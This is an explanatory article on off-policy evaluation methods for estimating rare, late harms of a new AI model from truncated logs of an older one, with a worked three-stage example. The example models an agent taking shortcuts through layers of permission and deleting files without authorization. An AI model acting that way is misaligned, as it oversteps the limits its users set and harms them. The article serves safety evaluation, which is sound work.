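# Estimating rare, late outcomes of a new AI policy from logs that end early

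## What is being estimated, and from what records?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision-making system would perform, using records that a different system produced. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies systems that choose one action after another. It matters most where trying out a new system is expensive or dangerous. Li, Li and Wu (2023), in *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs*, give medicine and education as examples.

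AI developers face the same problem. A developer has logs from a model already in service and wants to know how often a newer model that could replace it would cause some harmful outcome, such as an agent deleting files without permission. The outcome occurs in very few interactions, and only after many steps. The developer could release the new model and count, but that would expose users to the harm. The existing logs come from the old model, and many of them end before the interaction did.

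### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the process is in some state, the system picks an action, and the environment (the user, the tools, and everything else outside the system) moves the process to a next state. The chance of each next state depends on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is the running AI system. *OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models from logged data, treats a language model as a policy that maps prompts and their context to responses.

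The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the logs, here the old model, and the target policy is the one whose outcomes the developer wants to estimate, here the new model. The behaviour policy need not be a single model. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the logs may come from a mixture of language-model configurations, and the evaluator does not know the behaviour policy.

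The "Markov" assumption is that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show why this is useful with a process that has one state and two actions. Over twenty steps, there are more than a million possible action sequences, and no ordinary set of logs contains them all. But every sequence passes through the same state, so it is enough to learn what each action does there. Finding a state with this property is difficult for a conversation, and the example below avoids the difficulty by having only three states before the end.

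An episode is one interaction from its start to its true end. An absorbing state represents that end. The process never leaves this state and receives no further reward there. Jiang and Xie give the example of a user ending a conversation with a chatbot. Li and colleagues call a Markov decision process (MDP) absorbing if every policy, from every state, eventually reaches the absorbing state with probability one. They also assume a finite bound on the expected number of steps, so their framework excludes an agent that might loop forever.

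### A three-stage example

An agent works on a task with three stages, which could represent layers of permission that it bypasses. Each step is either normal or a shortcut. A normal step ends the task harmlessly with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the stage unchanged. A shortcut moves the agent to the next stage, and a shortcut in stage three causes the harm. In every stage, the old model takes a shortcut on 1% of its steps and the new model on 3%.

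Let s be the shortcut rate and p the chance of passing a stage, that is, of taking a shortcut before the task ends. The agent passes on the very next step with probability s. With probability 0.9(1 − s) it takes a normal step that does not end the task, and it is then back where it was, with the same chance p still ahead of it. So

p = s + 0.9(1 − s)p, which gives p = s / (1 − 0.9(1 − s)).

This ratio is 0.01 / 0.109 for the old model and 0.03 / 0.127 for the new model. Harm requires passing three stages in a row, each with the same chance p, so its probability is p cubed.

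| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts, share of steps | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of passing one stage | 9.17% | 23.62% |
| Episodes with harm | 0.0772% | 1.318% |
| Average steps, all episodes | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Average steps, harmful episodes | 27.5 | 23.6 |

The old model causes harm in about one episode in 1,295, and the new model in about one in 76. Tripling the shortcut rate multiplies the rate of harm by 17 rather than 27 (three cubed), because a model that takes more shortcuts also leaves each stage sooner and so has fewer steps on which to take one.

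The average episode lengths follow from the same numbers. On each step, the old model has a probability of 0.109 of leaving its current stage, either by taking a shortcut or by ending the task, so it stays for 1 / 0.109, or about 9.2, steps on average. This average is the same whichever way the stay ends. A harmful episode consists of three such stays, so it lasts about 27.5 steps on average. For the new model, each stay lasts about 7.9 steps on average. Most episodes of either model never get past stage one, so the average over all episodes is close to ten steps for both, much shorter than the average harmful episode.

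A real developer would not know any of these values for the new model. Here they are the true values to compare an estimate against.

### The outcome probability as an expected return

The outcome probability is the chance that an episode under a given policy ever reaches the outcome of interest. For the new model it is 1.318%. Most of the theory instead concerns the expected return. The analyst assigns each step a number called a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the expected return is its average over episodes.

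With the right choice of reward, the expected return equals the probability of reaching the outcome. Arming, Bartocci and colleagues (2018) state this standard result in *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs*. The step that enters the outcome earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and the outcome becomes an absorbing state. An episode's return is then 1 if it ever reaches the outcome and 0 otherwise, so the average return is the probability of a 1. This requires that no episode starts in the outcome, since no step would then enter it. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *J-P*, a paper on the verification of probabilistic programs, likewise treat reward as collected on entering a state, and they relate expected rewards to the probability of reaching a state.

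Because the outcome is absorbing, each episode counts at most one harm, so the expected return equals the probability of harm. If the agent could continue and cause the harm again, the expected return would be the expected number of harms. For example, if one episode in a thousand contained five harms and the rest contained none, the expected return would be 0.005, while the probability of any harm would be 0.001. Real interactions can continue after a harm, but later events don't change whether it occurred.

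The return must also be undiscounted. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. But deleting a file does as much harm at step 40 as at step 4. With γ = 0.99, the new model's expected return would fall from 1.318% to 1.058%, and the old model's from 0.0772% to 0.0598%. The old model's return falls by a larger proportion because its harms come later. Discounting also doesn't properly account for episodes ending. Li and colleagues point out that a discounted process is equivalent to one that stops with the same probability at every step, whereas in general the chance of stopping depends on the state. In the example, a normal step can end the task, but a shortcut in stage one cannot.

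Li and colleagues also write the expected return in terms of occupancy, the expected number of visits to a state-action pair in an episode. The expected return is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its average reward. In the example, only one pair, the shortcut in stage three, earns a reward, so its occupancy is the outcome probability. The new model reaches stage three in 5.58% of episodes, spends 7.87 steps there on average when it does, and takes a shortcut on 3% of those steps. The product is again 1.318%. This form uses the frequency of single steps rather than whole episodes, so importance weights, which correct for the difference between the two models, can apply to steps as well.

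### Coverage and error

Coverage is the condition that the logs contain every state-action pair the target policy can visit. Li and colleagues define it in terms of occupancy: wherever the target policy's occupancy is above zero, the behaviour policy's must be too. The example meets this condition because the old model takes both actions in every stage, but the data for stage three are sparse. Out of 10,000 old-model episodes, about 84 reach stage three, and only about 8 contain a shortcut there. If the old model had never taken that shortcut, its logs would hold no evidence of what the shortcut does, and no correction could supply it.

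An estimate from logs has two sources of error, bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over many hypothetical sets of logs and the true value. Variance measures how much the estimate scatters around that average from one set to the next. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value, equals the squared bias plus the variance.

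Suppose the developer calculates the fraction of harmful episodes among 10,000 complete old-model logs. This fraction is an unbiased estimate of the old model's outcome probability. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.028 percentage points. Since the true value is 0.077%, the relative error, meaning the error divided by the true value, is typically about 36%. For rare outcomes, the relative error is more informative than the absolute error. As an estimate of the new model's outcome probability, the same fraction has a bias of −1.24 percentage points, and its squared bias is about 2,000 times its variance. Collecting more old-model logs would reduce the variance but not the bias.

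### Termination and truncation

The calculation above used complete logs. An episode terminates when it reaches an absorbing state, which is its true end. It is truncated when the record stops while the episode is still running. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium*, a paper on a standard software library for reinforcement learning, that termination depends on the state the process has reached, while truncation comes from running out of time. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two. No reward follows termination, but more may follow truncation, and any calculation about the future has to estimate it. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of graphics-processor routines for reinforcement learning, applies the same rule by giving a terminated episode a continuation value of zero and requiring an outside value for a truncated one.

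Li and colleagues study the simplest kind of truncation, in which each log records at most H steps, where H is a fixed truncation level. Shorter episodes are logged in full, and longer ones are cut off after step H. With H = 20, many episodes that would have ended in harm have logs that show none, and counting them as safe biases the estimate downwards.

Step and token caps produce logs of roughly this kind. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one.) Inspect, an evaluation tool published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can stop a run after a set number of messages, tokens or seconds. An example in AISI's *setting limits* caps each run at about 500,000 tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated cyberattack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested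 could complete it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

Other causes depend on what is happening in the interaction. The text may fill the context window, the limit on how much a model can process at once. A safety filter may stop a response partway through, and the sample code in Anthropic's *handle streaming refusals* then resets the conversation, so the user's next message starts a blank record. Users also interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Claude classified the reasons for a large sample of interruptions. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the work presumably continued. In 7%, the user had received enough help to proceed alone, which is close to a true end.

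Software often records why a response stopped, but these labels are only partly useful here because they describe single responses, not whole episodes. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate values for a natural completion, a token limit, a full context window and a refusal. The agent toolkit Strands Agents also distinguishes a cancelled run from one that a guardrail stopped. A natural completion ends only the model's turn, and the user may reply a minute later. Joining turns into episodes can also be impossible. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests to its public interface into sessions.

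Whether a log stopped at a true end depends on the deployment being evaluated, so even a perfect record of why each log stopped would not settle it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a time limit that belongs to the task from one imposed only for convenience in collecting data. If the new model will run under the same 20-step cap as the old one, reaching the cap is a termination, and harms that would have come at step 25 are not part of its risk. If the cap applied only to the logging, reaching it is a truncation, and those harms count. How to treat a stop by a safety filter likewise depends on whether the filter will still be in place when the new model is deployed. Pardo and colleagues also show that when the limit belongs to the task, the state must include the time remaining, or the Markov property fails. In the example, an agent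 in stage one with two steps left cannot cause the harm, because that takes three shortcuts, but one with nineteen steps left still can.

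## Why do standard estimators struggle when the outcome is rare and late?

Rarity and lateness cause different errors. An estimator has few harmful episodes to learn from when the outcome is rare. If the outcome comes late, the estimator must correct for many differences between the two models that arise before the harm. Both problems exist without truncation, so this section assumes that every log runs to the true end of its episode.

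### Counting a rare outcome

Suppose the developer could run the new model n times and count the harmful episodes. Let v be the outcome probability. The fraction of harmful episodes has variance v(1 − v)/n. Its relative standard error, the standard deviation divided by the true value, is

√((1 − v) / (n v)), or about 1 / √(n v) when v is small.

Since n v is the expected number of harmful episodes, precision depends on how many harmful episodes the developer sees rather than the total number of episodes. To keep the relative error fixed, n must grow in proportion to 1/v. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 harmful episodes. Seeing that many takes about 7,500 runs of the new model, 129,000 runs of the old one, or 100 million runs for an outcome that occurs once in a million episodes. With 100,000 runs of the new model, the relative standard error would be 2.7%.

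General-purpose guarantees are much weaker than this. Jiang and Xie start from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of independent values between 0 and 1. For 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.36 percentage points, which is larger than the new model's outcome probability of 1.318%. The inequality uses only the range of the values, so it is no tighter for a rare outcome than for a common one.

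### Product importance sampling

The developer has only old-model logs, so the harms in them need reweighting. Write b(a|s) for the old model's probability of action a in state s, and π(a|s) for the new model's. The action ratio at step t is ρ_t = π(a_t|s_t) / b(a_t|s_t). Product importance sampling multiplies the ratios over a whole episode of T steps and uses the product as the episode's weight:

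w = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_T, and the estimate is the average of w × G over all logs,

where G is the episode's return, here 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities and environment probabilities. Both models face the same environment, so its probabilities cancel when one divides the new model's probability of an episode by the old model's. What remains is w. The estimate is therefore unbiased, and the developer never has to learn how the environment behaves.

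The method needs coverage and the old model's action probabilities. It does not need the Markov property, because the "state" in each ratio can be the entire history. Jiang and Xie note that the method can therefore be used when the evaluator cannot observe the true state.

In the example, a shortcut has a ratio of 0.03/0.01 = 3, and a normal step has a ratio of 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. A harmful episode contains exactly three shortcuts, so its weight is 27 multiplied by 0.98 once for each normal step. The average weight of a harmful old-model episode is 17.1, which is the probability of harm under the new model divided by the probability under the old one.

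The variance is the second moment, the average of the squared value, minus v². Within one stage, a harmful episode has some number of normal steps that do not end the task, then a shortcut. Each normal step contributes a factor of 0.9 × 0.9409/0.99 = 0.855364 to the second moment, and the shortcut contributes a factor of 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. Summing over every possible number of normal steps gives 0.09 / (1 − 0.855364) = 0.622. For three stages, the second moment is 0.622³ = 0.241. Subtracting v² and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.49 for a single log, about 37 times the true value. For 100,000 logs, the relative standard error is 37.2 / √100,000 = 11.8%.

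Nearly all of this error comes from rarity. The 100,000 old-model logs contain about 77 harmful episodes, and a count of 77 events has a relative standard error of 11.4% even if every event has the same weight. Variation in the weights adds the other 0.4 percentage points. The 100,000 old logs give about the same precision as 5,400 runs of the new model.

An unbiased estimator is right on average over many hypothetical sets of logs, but the developer has only one set, and the estimate from a smaller set can be far off. With 1,000 logs, there is a 46% chance that none contains the harm, and the estimate is then exactly zero. When one log does contain it, the estimate is typically near 1.7%.

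### How variance grows with length

The weights cause little trouble in the example because its episodes are short and contain at most three shortcuts. Averaged over all complete old-model episodes, the squared weight is only 1.56. Now consider a process with the same two shortcut rates that runs for a fixed number of steps, with shortcuts possible throughout. The second moment of one step's ratio is

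0.01 × 3² + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99)² = 0.09 + 0.9409/0.99 = 1.0404.

The ratios at different steps are independent here, so the second moment of their product over T steps is 1.0404 to the power T, which doubles about every 17.5 steps. It is about 2,760 after 200 steps and about 4 × 10⁸ after 500. The average weight is 1 at every length, so the variance is the second moment minus 1.

The weights average 1, but their variance is so large that a few logs carry almost all the weight. Over 500 steps, the old model takes 5 shortcuts on average and the new model takes 15. An old-model log with 5 shortcuts has a weight of about 0.01, while one with 15 has a weight of about 720. Only about one old-model log in 5,000 has 15 or more. Without enough of these logs, the estimate depends on episodes that are very different from the new model's.

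*Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) explains the general pattern. The logarithm of the product is a sum of many terms, so it is roughly normally distributed. The product is then roughly log-normal, with a long upper tail and a variance that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Researchers call this growth the curse of horizon, where the horizon is the number of steps. Jiang and Xie state a guarantee in which the squared error grows with C to the power of the horizon, where C is the largest action ratio. With C = 3 and 200 steps, this factor is far larger than the figure of 2,760, because most ratios in the example are close to 1. The growth is exponential in both cases, and it stays harmless only if the two policies become more alike as the episodes get longer.

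Lateness and rarity can also compound each other. Suppose that on every step of the three-stage example the model also picks one of two phrasings that affect nothing. The old model picks each half the time, and the new model picks the first 60% of the time. The outcome probability stays the same, but the relative standard error for 100,000 logs rises from 11.8% to 18.7%. If the new model picks the first phrasing 70% of the time, the error rises to about 1,180%. At 71% the variance is infinite, because the weights of long episodes grow faster than those episodes become rare. Two language models differ in wording throughout their outputs, and product importance sampling corrects for all of those differences, including the ones that don't affect the harm. An evaluator could leave the phrasing out of the action here, but only because we know in advance that it is irrelevant.

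### Per-decision and self-normalised weights

Per-decision importance sampling removes some unnecessary ratios. An action cannot affect a reward that came before it, so each reward needs only the ratios up to its own step:

estimate = average over logs of the sum over t of (ρ_1 × … × ρ_t) × r_t.

Per-decision weighting remains unbiased. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025) reports that it generally has lower variance than whole-episode weighting but still struggles on long tasks. It may not help when the outcome is late. In the example, the only reward comes on the last step of a harmful episode, so its per-decision weight is the full product and the error is still 11.8%. Xie and colleagues use the same case, a single reward at the last step, to illustrate the curse of horizon. But if an agent deleted files and then worked for another 200 steps,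 per-decision weights would leave out the ratios for those 200 steps. Treating the harm as an absorbing state has the same effect.

Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of logs:

estimate = (sum of w × G) / (sum of w).

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes dividing by the average weight as biased but consistent, meaning that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of logs grows. The paper also gives a per-decision version, which divides each step's weight by its average over the logs at that step. Both versions help when the total weight fluctuates. In the three-stage example, without the phrasings, the average weight of 100,000 logs is already within about 0.24% of 1, so dividing by it reduces the relative standard error only from 11.8% to 11.6%. Rescaling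 the weights doesn't add to the 77 harmful episodes in the logs.

When there are few logs, a self-normalised estimator is biased towards the old model's outcome probability. With a single log, the weight is divided by itself, so the estimate is that log's return, which on average equals the old model's outcome probability. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes how the estimator's expected value moves from the old model's value towards the new model's as logs accumulate. If the new model is more dangerous, a small set of logs therefore tends to give too low an estimate of its risk.

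Limiting the weights directly can introduce a much larger bias. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022; published in Statistical Science, August 2026) describes a version for single decisions that puts a floor under the behaviour policy's probabilities. In the example, a 2% floor at every step would halve the shortcut's ratio from 3 to 1.5. Each harmful episode contains three shortcuts, so its weight would fall to one eighth, and the average estimate would be 0.165% instead of 1.318%. The floor reduces the variance by shrinking the weights of the rare actions, which here cause the harm.

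Thomas and Brunskill argue that mean squared error is usually a better goal than unbiasedness, since accepting a little bias can greatly reduce variance. But this criterion can mislead when outcomes are rare. With 1,000 old-model logs, the error of product importance sampling is about 118% of the true value. Always estimating zero would give an error of exactly 100%, and therefore a lower mean squared error, even though it provides no information about the risk.

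### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids importance weights. It learns the function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. With harm as the only reward, Q(s, a) is the probability that the episode still ends in harm. The function satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + V(s′) ], where V(s′) = sum over a′ of π(a′|s′) × Q(s′, a′).

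Here r is the reward on the step, s′ is the next state, and V is zero after the true end of an episode. The algorithm starts with a guess for Q, usually zero everywhere. In each round, it uses the current guess to calculate r + V(s′) for every logged step, then fits a new Q to these targets by regression. After the last round, the estimate is the average of V over the starting states.

In the example, 100,000 old-model logs contain about 1,009,000 steps, and the reward is 1 on about 77 of them. In the first round, the regression target is 1 on those steps and 0 on all the others. A function that predicts zero everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.00008, so a regression can fit the data almost perfectly on average and still miss the harm completely. If a neural network treated the 77 rewarded steps as noise, the final estimate would be zero.

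Information about the harm also moves back to earlier stages slowly, one step per round. After the first round, only the stage-three shortcut has a value above zero. The second round carries some of that value to stage two, and the third carries it to stage one, where the estimated outcome probability is then 0.03³ = 0.0027%. After k rounds with perfect regressions, the estimate equals the probability of harm within k steps. For the new model, this is 0.63% after 20 rounds and 1.27% after 50, against a true value of 1.318%. A late outcome therefore requires many rounds, and errors from each round carry into the next. Jiang and Xie show that, with discounting, every exact round multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor γ. This guarantee does not cover the undiscounted outcome probability, where convergence depends on episodes ending soon enough.

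Fitted Q-evaluation can still do very well if the evaluator has the right states. With a separate value for each stage and action, and enough rounds, its relative standard error in the example is about 2.7%, as good as running the new model directly. It can combine evidence from different episodes, so it learns what tends to happen at stage two from the many episodes that get there, even if they never reach the harm. A stage-three shortcut always causes the harm, so a few observations of it are enough.

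The result changes if the regression cannot distinguish between the stages. In the old-model logs, only 0.77% of all shortcuts cause harm immediately. A regression that fits one value to all shortcuts and another to all normal steps would give an estimate of 0.236%, which is 82% too low. Collecting more logs does not remove this error. Jiang and Li observe that evaluators generally cannot measure such a bias from the data.

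Uehara and colleagues explain that the regression must be able to represent the true Q and must also satisfy completeness, which means that for every function it might produce in one round, it can represent the ideal target of the next. Enlarging the set of functions does not necessarily help, because each added function creates a new target that the regression must also represent. They also note that fitted Q-evaluation has no natural equivalent of cross-validation, the usual practice of choosing a model by its accuracy on data held back from training.

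The method tolerates gaps in the logs better than importance sampling does, because a regression can extrapolate from logged actions to similar ones. Uehara and colleagues make this precise for linear functions. But the extrapolation is only as accurate as the assumed form of the function, and Deshmukh and colleagues warn of high bias where coverage is poor.

### The doubly robust combination

The doubly robust estimator combines a fitted Q with importance weights, using each to limit the other's weakness. Jiang and Li define it step by step, working backwards from the end of each log. Let Q̂ and V̂ be the fitted functions, and set D to zero after the end. Then

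D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × [ r_t + D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ].

The estimate is the average value of D at the first step across the logs. The fitted functions predict the outcome, and the bracket measures how far the rest of the log departs from that prediction. The average of ρ_t × Q̂(s_t, a_t) over the old model's actions is V̂(s_t), so the two terms cancel, along with any error in Q̂. If the action probabilities are known, the estimate is unbiased for any Q̂ fitted on separate data. If they have to be estimated, the estimate is still consistent as long as either the action ratios or Q̂ converges to the truth, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust.

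The benefit depends heavily on the quality of Q̂. For 100,000 old-model logs of the example, the errors are as follows.

| Fitted function Q̂ | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 11.8% |
| One value per action, stages merged | 11.6% |
| Exact | 2.8% |

If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the doubly robust formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling. The Q̂ that merges the stages gave an estimate 82% too low when used alone. The doubly robust formula removes that bias but barely reduces variance, because the merged Q̂ predicts nearly the same low value in stage three as in stage one, and the large weighted prediction errors occur in stage three, which few logs reach. Fitting Q̂ on separate data makes this shortage worse, since a simple half-and-half split leaves about 39 harmful episodes for fitting Q̂ and 39 for the correction.

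Even an exact Q̂ does not remove the effect of length. Jiang and Li prove that it eliminates only the variance from the random choice of actions. The product of ratios still multiplies the environment's randomness, such as whether a normal step happens to end the task. In the version with two irrelevant phrasings and a 70% preference, an exact Q̂ reduces the relative standard error from about 1,180% to about 270%. Thomas and Brunskill's weighted form replaces the product weights with self-normalised ones, which lowers variance but adds some bias. In their simulations, another method, which blends this form with a purely model-based estimate, often had a mean squared error orders of magnitude below those of earlier methods.

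### What the Markov property makes possible

In general, no estimator that uses the full history can avoid the exponential growth. Uehara and colleagues compare the lowest mean squared error that any well-behaved estimator can reach with a large number of logs, with and without the Markov property. This error grows exponentially with the horizon if the Markov property doesn't hold and the two policies differ enough at every step. The Markov property limits the growth to at most the square of the horizon, as long as rewards are bounded and the new policy is never more than a fixed number of times as likely as the old one to be at a given state and action at a given step.

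Evaluators of AI agents who don't assume the Markov property must make other assumptions instead. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies interventions such as reviewing an agent's tool call before it runs. It assigns each intervention at random with probability one half and allows the agent's behaviour to depend on its entire history. As the paper notes, few logs may follow a given policy over a long horizon. A policy that never intervened at 20 such points, for example, would match only about one log in a million. To evaluate whole policies, Sawarni and colleagues model how each single intervention changes the final outcome, and their estimates depend on the assumed form of that effect.

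If the Markov property holds, an estimator can weight each logged step by its occupancy ratio, which compares how often the two models visit a state-action pair. In the phrasing example, an occupancy ratio includes the phrasing's ratio, 1.4 or 0.6, only once, no matter how many steps came before.

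## How does marginalized importance sampling work when episodes end?

Marginalized importance sampling weights each logged step by the occupancy ratio of its state-action pair. The developer cannot look up these ratios, because they depend on how often the new model would reach each state, so most of the method consists of estimating them from the old model's logs.

### The occupancy-ratio identity

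Write d_b(s, a) for the old model's occupancy of a pair and d_π(s, a) for the new model's. If R(s, a) is the pair's average reward, the new model's expected return is

v = sum over all pairs of d_π(s, a) × R(s, a).

Multiplying and dividing each term by d_b(s, a) gives

v = sum over all pairs of d_b(s, a) × w(s, a) × R(s, a), where w(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_b(s, a).

The second sum runs over the old model's visits, which the logs record. A developer who knew w could multiply each logged reward by its pair's ratio, sum the results within each log, and average over logs. The identity needs coverage, because the second sum leaves out any pair that the old model never visits. In the three-stage example, the occupancies and ratios are as follows.

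| State-action pair | Old model's occupancy | New model's occupancy | Occupancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one, normal | 9.083 | 7.638 | 0.84 |
| Stage one, shortcut | 0.0917 | 0.2362 | 2.57 |
| Stage two, normal | 0.833 | 1.804 | 2.17 |
| Stage two, shortcut | 0.00842 | 0.0558 | 6.63 |
| Stage three, normal | 0.0764 | 0.4262 | 5.58 |
| Stage three, shortcut | 0.000772 | 0.01318 | 17.07 |

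Normal steps in stage one have a ratio below 1 because the new model leaves that stage sooner. The ratios rise from stage to stage because the new model reaches later stages more often. Only the stage-three shortcut earns a reward, so the estimate is 17.07 times the fraction of logs that contain that shortcut.

The previous section found the same number, 17.1, for the average weight that product importance sampling gives a harmful old-model episode. The two match in general because a pair's occupancy ratio is the average, over all the old model's visits to that pair, of the product of action ratios up to that step. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes the change from products to their average as a form of Rao-Blackwellization, the statistical technique of replacing a random quantity with its average given the relevant information. Two episodes can arrive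 at the same pair with very different products. If the Markov property holds, that difference doesn't affect what happens next, so averaging it away removes variance without adding bias.

In the basic example, marginalized importance sampling has little variance to remove. With 100,000 logs, exact occupancy ratios give a relative standard error of 11.4%, compared with 11.8% for the product. But in the version with two irrelevant phrasings and the 70% preference, they cut the relative standard error from about 1,180% to 12.3%.

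All of this gain comes from treating different histories as the same state. If the state were the entire history, only one path would lead to each pair, so the average would include only one product. *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Uehara, Huang and Jiang, 2019) shows this formally: per-decision importance sampling is a special case of the paper's marginalized method, with histories as states.

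### How the method developed

Standard methods for estimating the ratio of two distributions need samples from both, but here there are none from the new model. Liu and colleagues instead used a balance condition, which says that the new model's occupancy of each state must match the flow into it from other states. The logs show how the environment moves between states.

They worked with processes that never end, and measured either the long-run average reward or the discounted reward. In one example, the states form a circle. The behaviour policy steps clockwise with some probability, and the target policy steps counterclockwise with the same probability. The variance of the product of action ratios grows exponentially with the number of steps. But by symmetry both policies spend the same share of time in every state, so the correct weight for a step is its own action ratio, however long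 the process has run. In simulations that included a taxi, a pendulum and traffic lights, their estimates generally improved as the logs got longer, while those from product weights tended to get worse.

Xie and colleagues treated the case of a fixed number of steps. Their method estimates a separate distribution over states for each step. It estimates the distribution at step t from the one at step t − 1 and the logged transitions between them, weighting each transition by its action ratio. This allows the environment to change over time, and it doesn't require the process to settle into a long-run pattern. However, the method treats stage one at step 4 and stage one at step 40 as different states, so over 50 steps the example would have 150 state ratios to estimate instead of three. A 50-step limit would also miss some of the harm, because the new model's probability of harm is 1.27% within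 50 steps and 1.318% in full. Fixed horizons remain common in theoretical work. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assumes a known number of steps and separate transition probabilities for each.

Both methods need the old model's action probabilities, but DualDICE, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2019, does not. It was the first of the "DICE" family of methods, which later included CoinDICE, a method that produces confidence intervals. DualDICE estimates the ratio by fitting an auxiliary function ν. The ratio for a pair is ν at that pair minus the discounted average of ν at the next pair.

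Uehara and colleagues introduce Minimax Weight Learning (MWL), which estimates the ratio for each state-action pair directly, also without the old model's action probabilities. They show that its central condition follows from differentiating DualDICE's loss. Most of their derivation doesn't require the data to come from a single behaviour policy, which is useful when logs come from several model versions. But MWL is still a method for discounted processes that never end. It also treats the data as separate transitions drawn from one stable distribution, which short episodes of different lengths don't naturally provide.

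### The flow equation when episodes end

Li and colleagues adapted MWL to absorbing problems in a method called MWLA, published in *Statistical Papers* in August 2024. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) notes that ending an episode in an absorbing state is a standard way to describe tasks with a goal. Earlier off-policy evaluation methods, however, mostly fitted such tasks into one of the other two frameworks.

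The occupancy in MWLA is undiscounted:

d_π(s, a) = sum over t of the probability that the new model is in state s and takes action a at step t.

The occupancies here add up to the average episode length, which is 10.2 steps for the new model. The total is finite because episodes end. A single occupancy can exceed 1, as the first row of the table shows. Discounted methods usually rescale occupancies so that they add up to 1.

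Let μ(s) be the probability that an episode starts in state s, and P(s|s′, a′) the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The flow equation for each pair outside the absorbing state is

d_π(s, a) = π(a|s) × [ μ(s) + sum over (s′, a′) of P(s|s′, a′) × d_π(s′, a′) ].

The bracket is the expected number of starts in s plus the expected number of arrivals there, and π(a|s) is the share of those visits on which the new model takes action a. In the example, every episode starts in stage one and can return there only through a normal step that doesn't end the task. If D is the expected number of visits to stage one, then D = 1 + 0.97 × 0.9 × D, so D = 1 / 0.127 = 7.87. No episode starts in stage two, so its expected visits are 3% of the visits to stage one plus its own returning visits, which comes to 1.86. The same calculation gives 0.44 for stage three.

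The absorbing state has no equation of its own. A step that ends the episode counts as a visit to the state-action pair where it happened but produces no arrival at a next pair, so its flow leaves the system.

### The error function and the min-max problem

The flow equation contains the new model's occupancies, which the logs do not show. Substituting w × d_b for d_π turns it into a condition on the weights that the logs can check. MWLA checks all the equations together with a test function q, which assigns a number to every state-action pair. Multiply each flow equation by q(s, a), add them up, and move everything to one side. The result is the error function:

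L(w, q) = sum of w(s, a) × q(s′, π) × d_b(s, a, s′)
− sum of w(s, a) × q(s, a) × d_b(s, a)
+ sum of μ(s) × q(s, π).

Here d_b(s, a, s′) is the expected number of times per old-model episode that action a in state s leads to s′, and q(s, π) is the average of q(s, a) over the new model's actions in s. The three terms represent reweighted arrivals, reweighted visits and starts. With the correct weights, L is zero for every q.

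We can estimate L directly from the logs. Each logged step contributes w(s_t, a_t) × [ q(s_{t+1}, π) − q(s_t, a_t) ], with q set to zero in the absorbing state. The estimate is the sum of these contributions within each log, averaged over logs, plus the starting term.

Suppose the developer set every weight to 1, so the logs were not reweighted. Let q be 1 for the stage-one shortcut and 0 for every other pair. Multiplying starts and arrivals in stage one by the new model's 3% shortcut rate gives 0.275 such shortcuts per episode, but the old model's logs contain 0.092 per episode. So L = 0.275 − 0.092 = 0.183, and the weights are wrong because L isn't zero.

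A single test function can miss an imbalance, so MWLA looks for the weights whose worst imbalance is smallest:

ŵ = the w that minimises the maximum over q of L(w, q)².

Doubling q doubles L, so the maximum would be infinite without a limit on the size of q. Li and colleagues require the squares of q's values to add up to 1. The starting term fixes the scale of the weights. The average-reward version of Liu and colleagues has no starting term, so setting every weight to zero would satisfy all the equations, and they have to normalise the weights separately.

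If the test function q is the new model's true Q, its probability of eventual harm from each pair, then L(w, Q) equals the true return minus the return that the weights would give on unlimited data. With all weights at 1, this difference is 1.24 percentage points, which is the bias from using the old model's harm rate as an estimate for the new one. So if the test functions include Q, a small maximum guarantees a small error in the return. Similarly, if q gives the expected number of future visits to one chosen pair, L equals the error in that pair's estimated occupancy.

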